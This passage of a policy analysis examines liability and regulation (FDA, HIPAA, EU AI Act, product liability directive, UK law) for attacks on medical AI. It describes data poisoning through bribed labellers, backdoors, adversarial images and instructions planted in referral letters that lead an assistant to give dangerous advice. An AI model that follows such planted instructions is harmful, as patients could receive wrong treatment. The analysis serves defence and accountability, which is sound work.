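Brian Anderson leads the Coalition for Health AI, a nonprofit whose members include hospitals and technology companies. In October 2026 he described a "standoff" between health systems and the companies building the most advanced models over "who's going to be responsible and control the agents" (Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*). He said that in most US states the health care provider is liable when something goes wrong with an AI tool, and that hospitals particularly fear agents leaving their protected systems and exposing patients' records.

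Responsibility for preventing an attack is hard to separate from control of the agent. If the agent runs on the AI company's servers and the company decides what it can do, the company is the one that can stop it, so the duty is the company's. If the hospital grants the permissions, the duty moves to the hospital. It is unreasonable for a hospital to want the freedom to give an agent access to everything while the company answers for the result, or for a company to keep the controls and disclaim responsibility for the consequences.

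Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers to be responsible for monitoring how their systems perform, because the systems are too opaque for a buyer to find the flaws. This argument is strong for a poisoned model but weak for an altered scan, because the altered scan is in the hospital's own archive.

AdvaMed, the US trade group for device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current ways of evaluating AI devices and to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. AI companies may also resist promising hospitals a broad indemnity, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care*. The argument for limiting their liability is that a company facing unpredictable claims may withdraw a useful product or never build it, harming patients who would have benefited, without their knowing it.

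This argument is sound where the developer could have done nothing, as when an insider erases a clot from an image. Where the developer could have added a cheap limit and didn't, liability is meant to impose the extra cost, so that the unsafe product becomes more expensive than the safe one. The claim that developers can't see local networks also applies less widely than it used to, because many AI products now run on the developer's or supplier's own servers, where the company can see every request and the hospital sees only the answers.

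Courts have not settled on an approach. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that US courts are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. This seems to conflict with Anderson's account, though Hilbert was describing AI in general and Anderson was describing health care. In an Alabama wrongful death case over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities, the developer was not held liable because its licence left the final medical decisions to doctors.

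If such licences always worked, the clinician's final responsibility would override every other test, and a developer could avoid the duty to prevent attacks by adding a sentence to its contract. The KevinMD opinion article *Clinical AI liability lands on you, not the vendor* (2026) argues that such terms are also bad for business, because doctors stop trusting a company once they read terms that put all the risk of the model's mistakes on their own licence to practise.

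### The doctor who distrusts a tampered output

Medical Protection's worry about doctors who reject an AI's advice has some experimental support. In a 2026 study in Nature Health, 282 mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a problem that AI software had flagged. About 75 percent found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's result available, compared with about 53 percent when the radiologist had read it first without the result and then again with it.

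The mock jurors judged a written case without expert witnesses or a jury discussion, so the exact percentages wouldn't carry over to a trial. But the 22-point gap is large, and the radiologist's error was the same in both versions, so the jurors seem to have cared about how the radiologist reached the decision.

Suppose a triage model flags three healthy-looking scans in a row, and the radiologist suspects that someone has tampered with it. If the suspicion is right, ignoring the flags does no harm and nobody will ask about it, but if it is wrong and one patient had a clot, the radiologist could face jurors who know that the software was correct. About half the participants in the study found a breach even after a careful double reading. Going along with the software is therefore often safest for the radiologist's career, which benefits a successful attacker. The pressure to do so will increase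 if using AI becomes part of reasonable care, as Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) predicts.

A radiologist can reduce this risk by recording an opinion before looking at the AI's result, noting the reason for any disagreement, and asking for a second reading or a repeat scan. An unaided first reading also defends against attack, because a tampered flag can't influence it. But it takes longer, and an emergency department that bought a triage model to save time may not want to do it for every scan. Doing it for a random sample and whenever the doctor has doubts would keep most of the benefit.

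The AMA's proposed protection for doctors who decline AI advice would help more against attacks than its protection for those who follow it. Doctors who can safely reject AI advice are useful against an attack, but present incentives discourage them from rejecting it. Protection for declining advice should cover only doctors who have examined the patient or the scan.

### When everyone is responsible

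In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson used the phrase "the problem of many hands" for decisions to which so many officials contribute that nobody seems responsible for the result. Medical AI has the same problem. According to Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026), an output depends on developers, data providers, the hospital's IT and care teams, the settings chosen at installation and the clinician who interprets it.

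Cognizant, a consultancy, cites the Epic Sepsis Model, which many US hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Outside researchers found that it missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis. The FDA had not cleared the model, because it counted as decision support, and checking it was left to each hospital. An attack could go unnoticed in the same way as this ordinary error if each hospital trusts that the developer has tested the model and the developer expects each hospital to validate it.

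Dividing liability for an attack among several parties can leave none of them with enough financial reason to prevent it. Suppose that any one of five parties could prevent an attack by spending $30,000 a year, and that the attack would otherwise do $100,000 of damage a year on average. If a court would divide the damages equally, each party expects to pay only $20,000 a year, so none of them spends the $30,000. If each instead had to pay the full damages, all five might act, spending $150,000 to prevent $100,000 of harm, or each might wait for another to act. Giving the whole duty to one party, preferably the one that can prevent the attack most cheaply, avoids both inaction and duplicate spending.

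Protections that need two parties create a different excuse. If the hospital's scanner doesn't sign images and the developer's software doesn't check signatures, each party can truthfully say that doing its own part alone would have prevented nothing. A court that asks whether one party's failure caused the harm could then find neither liable. The solution is to make each part a separate duty, which a regulator or an auditor can check before any attack happens.

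Making one party responsible also has a drawback, because the others may stop paying attention. A radiologist who knows that the developer will pay for a missed clot might look a little less carefully. Each weak point therefore needs one party with the main duty to protect it and another that makes a cheaper, specific and independent check.

### A duty for each weak point

An opinion article in Becker's Hospital Review divides responsibility roughly as Cognizant does. It makes developers responsible for design, the integrity of their datasets and honest claims about performance. Health systems are responsible for careful purchasing, local testing and cybersecurity, and clinicians for checking outputs in proportion to the risk. Neither scheme lists the model supplier separately, although a developer who rents a general-purpose model has usually never seen its training data. The table adds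 the supplier and assigns duties mainly to whoever can prevent an attack most cheaply.

| Weak point | Main duty | What it involves | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored images | Hospital | Limiting and logging who can change them, turning on signatures | Developer's software checks the signatures |
| Pictures that the sender controls, as in insurance claims | Insurer or other party relying on them | Random audits against the original records | Developer tests the model against manipulated pictures |
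| The model's sensitivity to small changes | Developer | Testing with adaptive attacks and publishing the results | Hospital asks for the figures before buying |
| Data behind a general-purpose model | Model supplier | Records of origin, screening, prompt warnings to developers | Developer tests open-ended medical answers |
| Medical images and labels used for training | Developer | Records of who supplied each item, relabelling a sample | Contributing hospitals control who can edit labels |
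| Updates | Developer | Announcing each change, keeping clean old versions | Hospital runs the new version in the background first |
| Outside documents that an assistant reads | Developer | Separating reading from acting, hard limits | Hospital supplies its own drug and patient data |
| The assistant's permissions | Hospital | Granting only what the task needs | Developer ships the product with risky permissions off |
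| The final decision | Clinician | Checking what is visible, recording disagreements | Hospital provides time, alerts and a way to report doubts |

The referring clinic should protect its own computers, but it isn't in the table because a hospital receives letters from hundreds of senders and can't rely on all of them to be secure. Treating every outside document as untrusted is cheaper than making every sender safe.

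Some attacks will succeed even if all the parties carry out these duties. The developer is better placed than the patient or the doctor to bear the losses, because it can insure itself and include the premium in the price. For attacks on things outside the developer's product, such as a convincing forgery in the hospital's archive, the hospital's insurer is the more natural payer. One large claim could bankrupt a small developer, which is why the AMA wants the law to require AI companies to carry adequate insurance. Without that insurance, strict liability would mostly be effective against companies that can already pay.

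Some duties should fall on either the customer or the developer, depending on the customer's size. A large hospital group can set an assistant's permissions sensibly, so it is reasonable to make it responsible for doing so. A rural clinic with no IT staff probably can't, but a developer can do it for hundreds of such clinics by choosing safe default settings. When a company sells a chatbot directly to the public, there is no hospital involved, so the company takes on the hospital's duties as well and can't reasonably pass them on to patients.

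## What does the law now require of developers, hospitals and clinicians?

The law imposes few duties to defend medical AI against attack. Lawmakers wrote most of the rules that apply to medical AI to address other concerns, such as network-connected pumps, patients' privacy or faulty household goods. The official texts that address attacks on AI most directly are a draft from the FDA, one article of the European Union's AI Act and a British code of practice. None of them binds medical device developers today, because the draft and the code are voluntary and the article won't apply to medical devices until August 2028.

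### American rules for connected devices

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act is the main US law on medical device security. It covers "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that an attacker could exploit. The FDA interprets "can connect" broadly, so a Bluetooth link or a USB port may be enough. The triage model in the chest-scan example would almost certainly qualify because it takes its images from a hospital network.

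The duties fall on the sponsor, here the developer, which is the company that asks the FDA for permission to sell the device. The sponsor must file a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses once the product is on sale, including a way for outsiders to report them. It must patch known weaknesses that pose an unacceptable risk on a regular schedule, and critical ones as soon as possible. It must also supply a software bill of materials, which lists the product's commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, describes this as a way to show where components came from.

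The list is the closest thing in US law to a record of a model's origins, but it covers software, not data. A developer who builds on a public image model may have to list that model, though the statute doesn't mention model weights. The developer doesn't have to say whose scans the model was trained on or who labelled them, so the list wouldn't change if an intruder had altered the labels on a research server.

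Section 524B doesn't bind the hospital that buys the device or the company that supplies its model. It also leaves out many older products. The duties took effect on 29 March 2023, according to Censinet, which sells risk-management software to hospitals, and apply to applications filed since then. A scanner that the FDA cleared in 2015 isn't covered until its maker changes it enough to need a new application.

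On 3 February 2026 the FDA reissued its guidance on how developers can meet these duties. The new version changed little of substance from the June 2025 one it replaced. DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) explains that the agency treated it as a "Level 2" update, a category for minor changes and clarifications, and made it to match new quality-management rules. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) notes that the recommendations are non-binding. A company can meet the statute in another way, but must then persuade the FDA's reviewers that its way works.

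### The FDA's draft on attacks against AI

The cybersecurity guidance applies to all connected devices. The FDA's draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) gives advice specific to AI. Its cybersecurity section lists data poisoning, model evasion (the FDA's term for adversarial examples and similar inputs), model theft, data leaks, and deliberate attempts to bias a model or make its performance drift. The list does not include prompt injection.

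Under the draft, developers should explain how their security testing fits the model's risks, and that testing should include at least penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break in, and fuzz testing, which feeds a program malformed input to see how it responds. Neither is likely to reveal the weaknesses the draft describes, because an adversarial example is a well-formed image and a backdoor stays hidden until its trigger appears. The section does not call for developers to report accuracy under an adaptive attack, which is the figure a hospital most needs.

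The FDA's suggested controls are more useful. For poisoning, they include authenticating the data and using cryptographic fingerprints to detect changes to it. For evasion, the FDA suggests adversarial training and asks developers to report how they managed any resulting loss of accuracy. To do so, they would have to examine the gap in accuracy between defended and undefended versions, which published results often leave out.

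The FDA's other suggestions are doubtful. It lists adversarial training as a control for poisoning, although this mainly teaches a model to resist altered inputs. It also proposes countering forged data with secure multi-party computation, which lets several institutions train a model without showing each other their data. But secure aggregation, one such technique, stops the server from seeing which hospital sent a poisoned update.

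In July 2026 the FDA's website still labelled the guidance a draft and "not for implementation". The agency had put the final version on the B-list in *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, which meant that it intended to publish it by 30 September if resources allowed. The final version would not be binding either. In FDA guidance, "should" means that something is recommended but not required.

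Separate FDA guidance, final since August 2025, matters more for updates. Under a predetermined change control plan, a developer describes future changes to a model in its original application and can then make them without applying again. The FDA allows this because AI products may need repeated adjustment, according to National Law Review. The agency reviews the plan and the method, but may never see the retrained model.

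Oversight after sale is also lighter than many hospitals probably assume. Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the developer shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In the January 2025 draft, the FDA says it generally doesn't require these applications to include a plan for monitoring performance, or check at that stage whether the developer follows the quality-system rules. Developers must still report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, but someone first has to connect the injury to the software.

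### Software that falls outside the device rules

Section 524B doesn't apply to software that isn't legally a device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed several kinds of health software from the definition of a device, including programs that handle billing and claims. It also excluded some tools that advise health professionals, if the professional can independently review the basis for the advice. That exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images.

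For the patient with the chest scan, the triage model is therefore a device, but the program that turns the visit into billing codes is not. An assistant that summarises old notes for the doctor may well be outside the rules too, depending on what it recommends and how much of its reasoning it shows. The FDA has been relaxing oversight of tools whose analysis clinicians can review for themselves, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*.

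The exemption assumes that a doctor who can see the basis for a recommendation can judge it. That assumption is reasonable for honest mistakes but much weaker when someone has planted a false note in the record, because the doctor then reviews the false note as part of that basis. So section 524B often doesn't cover the assistants most exposed to prompt injection. Other laws still apply to them, including consumer-protection law and the privacy rules described next. Some states also have their own rules, though Utah has waived a few of its rules for a pilot.

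### What HIPAA requires of hospitals

The HIPAA Security Rule binds health care providers that bill electronically, health plans, and their contractors that handle patient data. That usually includes a developer or model supplier that processes identifiable records for a hospital. The rule doesn't mention AI, but several of its requirements match the low-regret measures described earlier. A hospital must analyse the risks to its electronic patient data, give every user a separate identity, and keep activity records that it can examine. The hospital whose technician used a shared password to alter scans would already be breaking the rule.

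The rule also requires hospitals to protect patient data from improper alteration. It includes a specification for electronic means of confirming that nobody has altered the data, and checking a digital signature on a scan fits that description. But the specification is "addressable" rather than "required". A hospital must consider whether the measure is reasonable and appropriate, and if it decides otherwise, it can document its reasons and use an alternative where that makes sense. Few hospitals check image signatures, which the rule allows under these conditions.

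In January 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services proposed a stricter version of the HIPAA Security Rule. According to the law firm Clark Hill, the proposal would largely remove the distinction between required and addressable measures and would require an inventory of technology. The firm calls it potentially the most significant revision in more than a decade.

McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) reports that the department had expected to finish the proposal in May 2026 but then moved it to a list of long-term actions with a target of July 2027. Clark Hill suggests that officials may be reconsidering or narrowing it. The department finished a separate, large HIPAA rule in November 2026. National Law Review's *Major HIPAA Privacy Rule Overhaul* (2026) explains that this rule changes the Privacy Rule, mostly on patients'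 access to their records, and leaves the Security Rule as it was, although some people described it as a security update.

Even the stricter version would not cover much of the data that attackers might poison. HIPAA protects information about identifiable patients, but developers usually train on scans from which hospitals have removed names and other identifiers. Once that is done properly, the Security Rule no longer applies to the copies, so a hospital that must guard its archive has no duty under this rule to guard the research collection made from it.

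### Suing after an attack in the United States

Compensation for injured patients is mostly a matter of state law. A patient who sues a doctor for malpractice has to show that the doctor fell below the professional standard of care, usually with testimony from other doctors. No special standard exists for using AI tools or for spotting tampering, so a jury would have to decide what a competent doctor should have noticed.

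A claim against the developer can rest on negligence or product liability, though courts haven't agreed on whether software is a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims over a chatbot's design go ahead, but that was an early ruling and the case concerned a companion app. The Supreme Court held in 2008 that patients generally can't bring state-law claims against devices that passed the FDA's most demanding review if those claims would impose requirements different from the federal ones. Devices cleared through the 510(k) route mostly lack this protection, so the ruling would help few AI developers.

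An American defendant can argue that the attacker's deliberate crime was the real cause of the harm. This argument works best when the attack was unforeseeable, which developers will find harder to claim about poisoning now that the FDA has described it in a public, though non-binding, document. In some states a jury can also assign a share of the fault to an absent wrongdoer. If it assigned 70 percent to an attacker whom nobody can find, the patient might collect only 30 percent of the damages.

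### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act is the first major law to name these attacks and require defences against them. *Article 15*, published on the European Commission's help site for the Act, requires developers of high-risk systems to build in appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, they must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components and inputs designed to make the model fail. A separate article requires them to document where their training data came from. Medical devices that are AI or contain it count as high-risk if an independent body has to assess them before sale, as it does for most diagnostic software in the EU.

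Article 15 repeatedly uses the word "appropriate" but doesn't specify how much accuracy a model may lose under attack. It requires systems to resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties" to alter their outputs. An intruder in the image archive fits that description, but a billing office with its own login is arguably neither unauthorised nor a third party. A later sentence on inputs designed to cause mistakes isn't limited to unauthorised third parties, so a court could decide either way on whether the article covers manipulation by the billing office. Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, also identify shortcomings in the article and try to match its legal terms to those that machine-learning researchers use.

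Technical standards should supply the missing detail, and a developer who follows the official ones is presumed to comply. But the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

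Those delays are one reason the EU postponed the rules. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the duties for AI in medical devices start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Systems that are high-risk because of their use, including software for sorting patients in emergency care, have until 2 December 2027. Products already on the market on the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but developers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A developer could therefore sell a fragile model to a private clinic in July 2028 and leave it largely as it is.

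The duties could also be reduced before they take effect. The same regulation lets the Commission limit parts of the AI Act, including Article 15, where device law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission must set out the details by 2 August 2027. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026) describes this as a way to deal with overlaps. A December 2025 proposal would go further and make device law the main framework for medical AI, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026).

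Device law is a weaker substitute on this point. The Medical Device Regulation has applied since 2021 and binds anyone who sells a device in the EU. Under its safety requirements, developers must follow the state of the art in software, including information security, and protect devices as far as possible against unauthorised access that could stop them working as intended. These duties cover an intruder who breaks into the product, but they don't mention poisoned data or altered images, which an attacker can use without access to the device.

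Hospitals and doctors have lighter duties than developers under the AI Act, with the same start dates. Deployers, which include hospitals and doctors in private practice who buy a tool, must follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. Since August 2025, suppliers of general-purpose models have had to give documentation to the developers who build on them, and suppliers of the most powerful models must also test them against attacks. From 2028, a medical developer and its model supplier will need a written agreement on the information and technical access the developer needs to comply. This rule exempts many free, open-source components, but not general-purpose models.

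### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) sets strict liability rules for defective products. It replaces a 1985 directive that didn't mention software. The new directive lists software as a product and covers products first sold or put into service after 8 December 2026. (Many summaries give 9 December, the date in the original text until a correction in May.) Member states had to pass national laws by 9 December 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *New directive on liability for defective products*.

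A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, courts must consider "safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements", among other factors. Weak security, such as a model that is easily fooled, can therefore make a medical AI product legally defective even if it works perfectly when nobody is attacking it.

The rule that matters most for attacks is that a developer's liability to the patient doesn't shrink when a defect and somebody else's act together cause the harm. Suppose an attacker plants an instruction that leads a defective hospital assistant to recommend a dangerous drug, the patient suffers €400,000 of damage, and a judge thinks the attacker deserves 70 percent of the blame. The developer still owes the patient €400,000 and can try to recover the amount beyond its own share from others. Only the patient's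 own fault can reduce what the developer owes.

The patient has to show that the product was defective. If an insider erased a clot from a stored scan, the triage model worked correctly, and the patient cannot get compensation from the developer under the directive. A claim against the hospital would depend on national negligence law.

Several other provisions favour patients:

- A developer can't escape by arguing that the defect appeared after the sale if it came from software, an update or a missing security update within the developer's control. Being able to supply updates is enough to count as control.
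- A court can order the developer to hand over evidence, and must presume a defect if the developer refuses. It must also presume one if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient needs only to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely.
- The supplier of a defective component is liable alongside the developer, and the patient can claim the full amount from either.
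- No contract can limit what the injured person may claim.

The last of these protects the patient, but it has less effect on indemnity clauses than it might seem, because a hospital can still promise to repay the developer afterwards.

Anyone who develops a product for their own use counts as its manufacturer, and so does anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then puts it into service. A university hospital that trains its own triage model, or heavily retrains one it bought, could therefore be liable as a manufacturer.

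The directive covers only death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data, so an insurer that paid manipulated claims can't use it. It excludes free software that nobody supplies commercially, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for that product. A developer also avoids liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge. Patients have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the harm, the defect and who was responsible. Their right to sue normally ends ten years after the product went on sale, or 25 years if the injury takes a long time to appear, which could matter for a missed cancer.

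The EU has no common malpractice rule for doctors who use AI. The Commission dropped its proposed AI liability directive in 2025, so malpractice remains a matter of national law, which few countries have updated. In 2025 the World Health Organization's European office reported on a survey of 50 of the 53 countries in its region, which extends well beyond the EU. Fewer than one in ten had liability standards for AI in health care, and 86 percent named legal uncertainty as a barrier to adopting it.

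### Britain and the meaning of "product"

The Consumer Protection Act 1987 gives people in the UK much the same right against makers of defective goods as the old European directive did. It defines a product as "any goods or electricity", a definition written without downloadable software in mind. The Act covers a model built into a scanner, because the model is part of a physical product, but probably not one that a hospital rents over the internet. The English Court of Appeal decided in 2018 that software supplied electronically was not "goods", but the EU's Court of Justice took the opposite view in the same dispute in 2021. That case was about a sales agent's commission, so it doesn't settle the question for an injured patient. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, took on a review of the Act in 2025, partly because of software and AI.

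Without the Act, a patient has to prove negligence. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, issued a draft on harms caused by AI in January 2026. Its starting point is that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't be liable, so people and companies must be held responsible under ordinary legal principles. The group's statements don't bind courts, although judges relied on an earlier one about cryptocurrency. For doctors, the usual test is whether a responsible body of fellow professionals would have done the same, provided their view is logically defensible.

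Britain's pre-sale rules for medical devices are older than the EU's. They still derive from European directives of the 1990s and let the makers of much standalone software certify it themselves. Developers selling to the National Health Service (NHS), and the NHS organisations that install their products, must also follow clinical safety standards that require a documented assessment of hazards. None of these rules mentions attacks on AI. The government's January 2025 code of practice on the cyber security of AI covers data poisoning and prompt injection and asks developers to keep track of their models and data, but it is voluntary.

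The table shows where each rule stood in early December 2026.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Names attacks on AI? | Binding? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US section 524B | Developers applying to sell connected devices | No | Yes | In force since March 2023 |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance | The same developers | Not specifically | No | Reissued February 2026 |
| FDA draft on AI devices | Developers of AI devices | Yes | No | Issued January 2025, still a draft in July 2026 |
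| HIPAA Security Rule | Providers, insurers and their contractors | No | Yes | In force, with a stricter version delayed to at least July 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Developers of high-risk systems | Yes | Yes | Starts in August 2028 for medical devices |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Device developers | No | Yes | In force |
| EU product liability directive | Developers, component suppliers, importers | No, but courts must weigh cybersecurity | Yes, through national laws | Covers products sold after 8 December 2026 |
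| UK Consumer Protection Act 1987 | Makers and importers of goods | No | Yes | In force, but probably excludes standalone software |
| UK AI cyber security code | Developers and operators | Yes | No | Published January 2025 |

### One poisoned update under three legal systems

Suppose somebody bribes a contractor who labels scans for the developer of a triage model. The contractor marks clots as clear in a few hundred scans, all from one small group of patients. The developer retrains its model, and the new version passes the usual tests. In January 2027 the developer sends it to hospitals in Boston, Lyon and Leeds. Over the following year, each hospital misses clots in two patients from that group.

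In Boston, the developer had no specific legal duty to check who had labelled the scans. The FDA's draft guidance suggests authenticating data but doesn't require it. If the retraining fitted the plan the FDA had already accepted, nobody at the agency looked at the new version. HIPAA requires the hospital to protect patient records but not to test a vendor's model. The developer has a duty to patch, but only once somebody knows there is something to fix. An injured patient could sue and might win, but the parties would argue about whether software is a product, whether the developer could have foreseen the bribe and how much of the blame belongs to the contractor. The developer would have a weaker case for blaming the contractor if the contractor worked under its control.

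In Lyon, the developer will have to document the origin of its data and guard against poisoning from August 2028, though perhaps not if the model was already on sale by then. The patient is much better placed to get compensation if the product was new. If the hospital bought it in 2025, the old liability rules may still apply, unless the update changed the product so much that it counts as a new one. Under the new rules, the bribe doesn't change what the developer owes, and the developer can't argue in its defence that the defect arrived in an update.

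The developer's best remaining defence would be that nobody could have discovered the problem. That argument has some force for a well-made backdoor, since data filters and benchmark tests have both failed to catch poisoning in experiments. It is weaker here, because a second reader who checked a sample of the labels might have found scans with clots marked as clear. The defence depends on what anyone could have discovered, so a developer can't rely on its own failure to look. Patients are therefore most likely to go uncompensated when the poisoning is hardest to detect.

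In Leeds, the patient would probably have to prove that somebody was careless. The developer would reply that it had run the usual tests, and the hospital that it had assessed the product as the NHS standards require. Both replies might succeed. If the model had come built into a scanner, the 1987 Act would apply, but a maker has a defence if it shows that the defect wasn't there when it supplied the product, and this defect arrived later by download.

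| Question | Boston | Lyon | Leeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer check where its labels came from? | Recommended only | From August 2028, with exceptions for older products | Recommended only |
| Does anyone outside the company review the update first? | Not if it fits an accepted plan | Only if the change is significant | Often not |
| Does the contractor's bribe reduce what the developer pays? | Possibly, depending on the state | No | Possibly, if the developer wasn't careless |
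| What would most likely leave the patient unpaid? | Disputes over software, foresight and shares of blame | An older product, or a defect that nobody could have found | No proof of negligence |

A French patient thus has the strongest claim, even without having bought or signed anything, and the developer has a financial reason to check its labels well before 2028. But no one will sue over the software unless someone suspects it, and no rule in any of the three cities requires the hospitals to pool the error counts that might raise that suspicion.

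## How can those duties be enforced, and what has Utah's prescribing pilot shown?

A duty to defend a medical AI system has little effect if nobody finds out when a party neglects it. A party has a financial reason to take a precaution only if

q × F > B

A precaution pays for itself only if its cost, B, is less than qF, where F is what the party would lose if others proved that it had skipped the precaution and q is the chance of that happening. Suppose a developer could save $200,000 a year by not testing its model against adaptive attacks, but would lose $2 million in damages and lost customers if others proved it had skipped the tests (both figures are invented). Testing pays for itself only if the yearly chance of such proof is above 10 percent. The developer may think the chance is much lower, because no attack on a clinical model has been publicly confirmed so far.

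Contracts and the threat of withdrawal from use raise F. Outside testing, logs, incident reports and inspections raise q. Insurance makes it more likely that a small company can pay.

### What a purchase contract can require

A hospital can use its purchase contract to require things that the law only recommends or leaves out. Vague terms are hard to enforce because the developer can nearly always argue that it met them. A useful term sets a number or a date, and a consequence for missing it. The terms in the table are invented examples.

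| Subject | Hard to enforce | Easier to enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Security tests | Testing to industry standards | Accuracy with and without an adaptive attack, before purchase and after each major update |
| Patches | Timely updates | Critical flaws fixed within 14 days, with a daily reduction in the fee after that |
| Notice of breaches | Prompt notice | Notice within 72 hours, including of flaws that outside researchers report |
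| Records | Reasonable logs | Inputs, outputs and model versions kept for an agreed number of years |
| Indemnity | Hospital covers all the developer's losses | Each party covers losses from the weak points it controls |

The penalty for a late fix has to be larger than what the developer saves by delaying. If an urgent fix costs the developer $40,000 and one hospital can withhold only a month's fee of $10,000, the developer saves money by being late, but if 50 hospitals have the same term, the delay costs it $500,000. Small hospitals therefore have a good reason to buy through a group with standard terms, since a rural clinic can rarely negotiate terms on its own.

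Contracts can't enforce these duties on every developer. MONAI Label, the free program that AI agents broke into in September 2026, went weeks without a corrected release. A hospital that had downloaded it had no supplier to hold to a deadline and could only take the program off the network until a fix arrived.

The AMA objects to indemnity clauses that pass a developer's losses to the hospital. The last row of the table is a compromise. The hospital would pay if its shared passwords let an intruder into the archive, and the developer would pay if its assistant sent a patient's record to an outside address because it did not separate reading from acting.

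### Testing by outsiders

A developer that tests its own product chooses the attacks and decides whether to publish the results. An outside tester is more useful, but only if it can test the version patients will use, knows the defences, and is allowed to share the results with the buyer. The tester's future work also shouldn't depend on pleasing the developer.

Utah has one of the few official processes that include testing a product for weaknesses. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, part of the state's Department of Commerce, can temporarily suspend particular state rules for one company if the agency that enforces those rules agrees. Under the office's *Regulatory Relief Process*, a health care applicant lets state staff try the product and probe it for weaknesses. If the product generates text or images, the company also submits a list of the attacks it has tried. The office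 reviews the company's insurance policy before signing an agreement.

This leaves two gaps. The office sometimes accepts promises of future safeguards, so a product can start without them. Companies must also publicly report how often doctors disagreed with the AI, but they don't have to report how well it withstood attacks.

A test result also applies only to the kinds of attack the tester tried. If 300 varied attempts all fail, the true success rate for attempts of that kind is very probably below 1 percent (3 divided by 300). A new kind of attack could still work every time, and the next update could bring back an old weakness, so the contract should require a new test for each major version.

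### Telling an attack from an error

When an AI system has harmed a patient, an investigator can often find the cause by running the decision again, if someone kept the exact input, the exact model version and settings, the output, and a record of what people did with it. For a language model, the input includes the doctor's question, the developer's standing instructions, and every document the software fetched. The table shows what the investigator might find after a missed clot or a dangerous summary.

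| Result of running it again | Likely explanation | Who has to answer first |
|---|---|---|
| The stored scan fails its signature check | Someone changed it after capture | Hospital |
| The scan is genuine, and only the newest model version misses the clot | Faulty or poisoned update | Developer |
| The summary changes when the investigator removes one passage from a letter | Planted instruction, or an honest mistake in the letter | Developer and hospital |
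| A clean copy of the same version gets the scan right | Tampering with the machine that ran the model, or random variation | Whoever runs the machine |
| Every version makes the same mistake on a genuine scan | Ordinary error, or manipulation before capture | Developer |

If the hospital kept only the answer, these explanations remain possible, and each party can choose one that blames someone else. The patient then loses, because the patient has to prove the case.

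A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so the investigator has to run the case many times with and without the suspicious passage. Suppose the model gives the dangerous advice in 60 of 100 runs with the passage and in 2 of 100 without it. The chance that the passage caused the error is about (60 − 2) / 60, or 97 percent. If the model gives the same advice in 40 of 100 runs without the passage, the chance falls to 33 percent. American civil courts usually ask whether the alleged cause more likely than not produced the harm, so the passage would probably not count as the cause in the second case, and the investigator should look at the model itself.

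How long hospitals keep records matters as much as what they record. The EU's AI Act will require them to keep logs for at least six months, but Abtahi and colleagues estimate that a poisoned model can go unnoticed for a year, so a hospital that kept its logs only for the minimum period could delete them before anyone noticed the problem. Suppliers also regularly retire old versions of their models, so contracts should require them to keep each version or rerun cases on request.

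Storage is fairly cheap because hospitals already keep the scans, so the log needs only each image's digital fingerprint and a pointer to the file. The bigger problem is that the logs also contain patients' letters and conversations, which are worth stealing. The logs also need protection from the attacker, who may try to erase the evidence. One method is to include a fingerprint of the previous entry in each new one. Changing or deleting an entry then leaves a detectable mismatch, as long as a copy of the latest fingerprint is on a separate machine.

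### Reports, insurance and inspection

Somebody has to collect reports from many hospitals, because one hospital may see only a single odd case. American hospitals must already tell the FDA within ten working days if a medical device may have caused a death, but they usually don't have to report an attack that a doctor catches before it harms anyone. The newer Utah pilots have a stricter rule. Companies must report a critical system failure, a data breach or a severe injury within 24 hours, and the system then goes back to having a doctor check every case, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Even this rule doesn't clearly cover a weakness that a researcher demonstrates before anyone is hurt, which is when a report is most valuable.

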